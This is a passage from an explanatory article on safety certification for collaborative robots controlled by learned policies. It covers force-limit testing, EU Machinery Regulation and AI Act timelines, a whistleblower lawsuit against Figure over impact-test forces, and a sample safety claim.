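Without such a monitor, it is practical to run the research filter on top of the robot's own rated functions for limiting speed and force. The filter keeps ordinary movement smooth and well below the rated limits. If it fails, the rated functions stop the arm. The safety claim should then rely only on the rated functions, and the engineer should measure contact forces with the filter switched off, because a test with it on would not show how hard the robot hits when the filter fails.

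### When a policy replaces the program

A learned policy does not follow a fixed path along which testers could measure the worst contacts. It also replaces the task program, which ISO counts as part of the application, so retraining the policy arguably creates a new application even if the hardware has not changed.

One response is to certify the policy itself. To show from operating experience, with 95% confidence, that a policy causes fewer than one dangerous contact per million hours (the upper end of the PL d range), a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without one. That would take 1,000 robots 125 days of continuous work. The count would start again after retraining. Hours in one factory would also be weak evidence about safety in another.

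Certifying the limit takes far less work than certifying the policy. The engineer bypasses the policy and drives the arm into the measuring device as hard as the rated functions allow, in the worst poses. The policy can't command a harder contact, so the result also applies to movements nobody has seen and to later versions of the policy.

This works only if the policy can't change the safety settings. Many robots need the mass of their load as a setting, and if the policy supplies it, the policy's estimate becomes part of the safety function. Fixing the setting at the heaviest permitted load avoids this. A retrained policy may also pick up new objects or reach into gaps that the old one avoided, creating contacts that aren't on the list.

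Ferraro and colleagues note that the robot's manufacturer must tell installers which tests to repeat after a hardware or software change that can affect safety functions. For a retrained policy, a sensible minimum is to confirm that the safety settings are unchanged, review the list of contacts and remeasure a few of the worst ones. A new tool, load, layout or limit calls for new measurements of every contact it affects.

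Certifying the limit doesn't replace the separate checks for low-energy harm, such as handing someone the wrong medicine.

### European rules for safety components that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly distinguishes between a policy and the functions that protect people from it. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some older summaries give the uncorrected date, 14 January.

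The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires an independent body to assess six categories of product. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in, though the body then assesses only those systems.

On a plain reading, a policy that only performs the task, with a conventional rated limit beneath it, falls outside both categories, while a learned person detector that raises or lowers the speed limit falls inside. It is less clear whether a network still counts as "self-evolving" once its developers freeze it after training. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, but that is one blog's interpretation. A manufacturer with a frozen person detector would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

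The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the Act's requirements for these systems into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. EUROGIP says manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, and the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full.

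Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Whatever the law eventually requires, a robot builder can keep such a record by logging sensor readings, policy commands and every intervention by a limit.

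The EU listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows it can presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But IBF Solutions says the listing is under the old Machinery Directive, so anyone selling a robot after 20 January 2027 should check the standard's status under the new regulation.

### An impact figure needs its test conditions

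A lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure shows why the test report matters as much as the result. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that impact tests on the F.02 robot produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Figure denies the allegations. Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company dismissed him for poor performance and would refute his claims in court.

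Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret on its own. In the skull tests described in the previous section, foreheads broke at an average of about 2,000 N in one study and 4,700 N in another, so double that force could mean 4,000 N or 9,400 N. A reader would also need to know the robot's speed, the stiffness of the target, whether the target could recoil and which safety functions were on.

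The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses, according to the law firm DDG's summary, *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Any company that deploys learned policies needs such a system, because a near miss may be the first sign of a contact missing from the company's list.

### A model safety claim

A useful claim is short enough for the people who work beside the robot to read and specific enough for someone else to check. This example uses invented test results for the 5.545 kg arm:

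> Unless a safety function fails, this arm will not strike or squeeze a worker's trapped hand or forearm with more than 140 N or 180 N/cm² while it sorts plastic parts at this bench. To enforce this, two PL d safety functions keep every part of the arm below 0.10 m/s and limit the motors' push to 50 N at any point of contact, whatever the policy commands. The claim assumes parts of at most 0.5 kg, the padded gripper, adult workers, a fixed guard that keeps heads out of reach, and a policy that cannot change the safety settings. It does not rely on the policy's training or on the energy filter. We measured the 12 worst contacts on our list ten times each, using the heaviest part and a measuring device with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, with the energy filter off. The highest readings were 128 N, compared with a calculated 134 N, and 95 N/cm². The claim does not cover a worker who moves quickly into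 the arm, prolonged or repeated contact, sharp or hot objects, dropped parts or sorting mistakes. After any change to the gripper, parts, layout or safety settings, we will remeasure the affected contacts. After retraining the policy, we will review the list of contacts and remeasure the worst before anyone works beside the robot.
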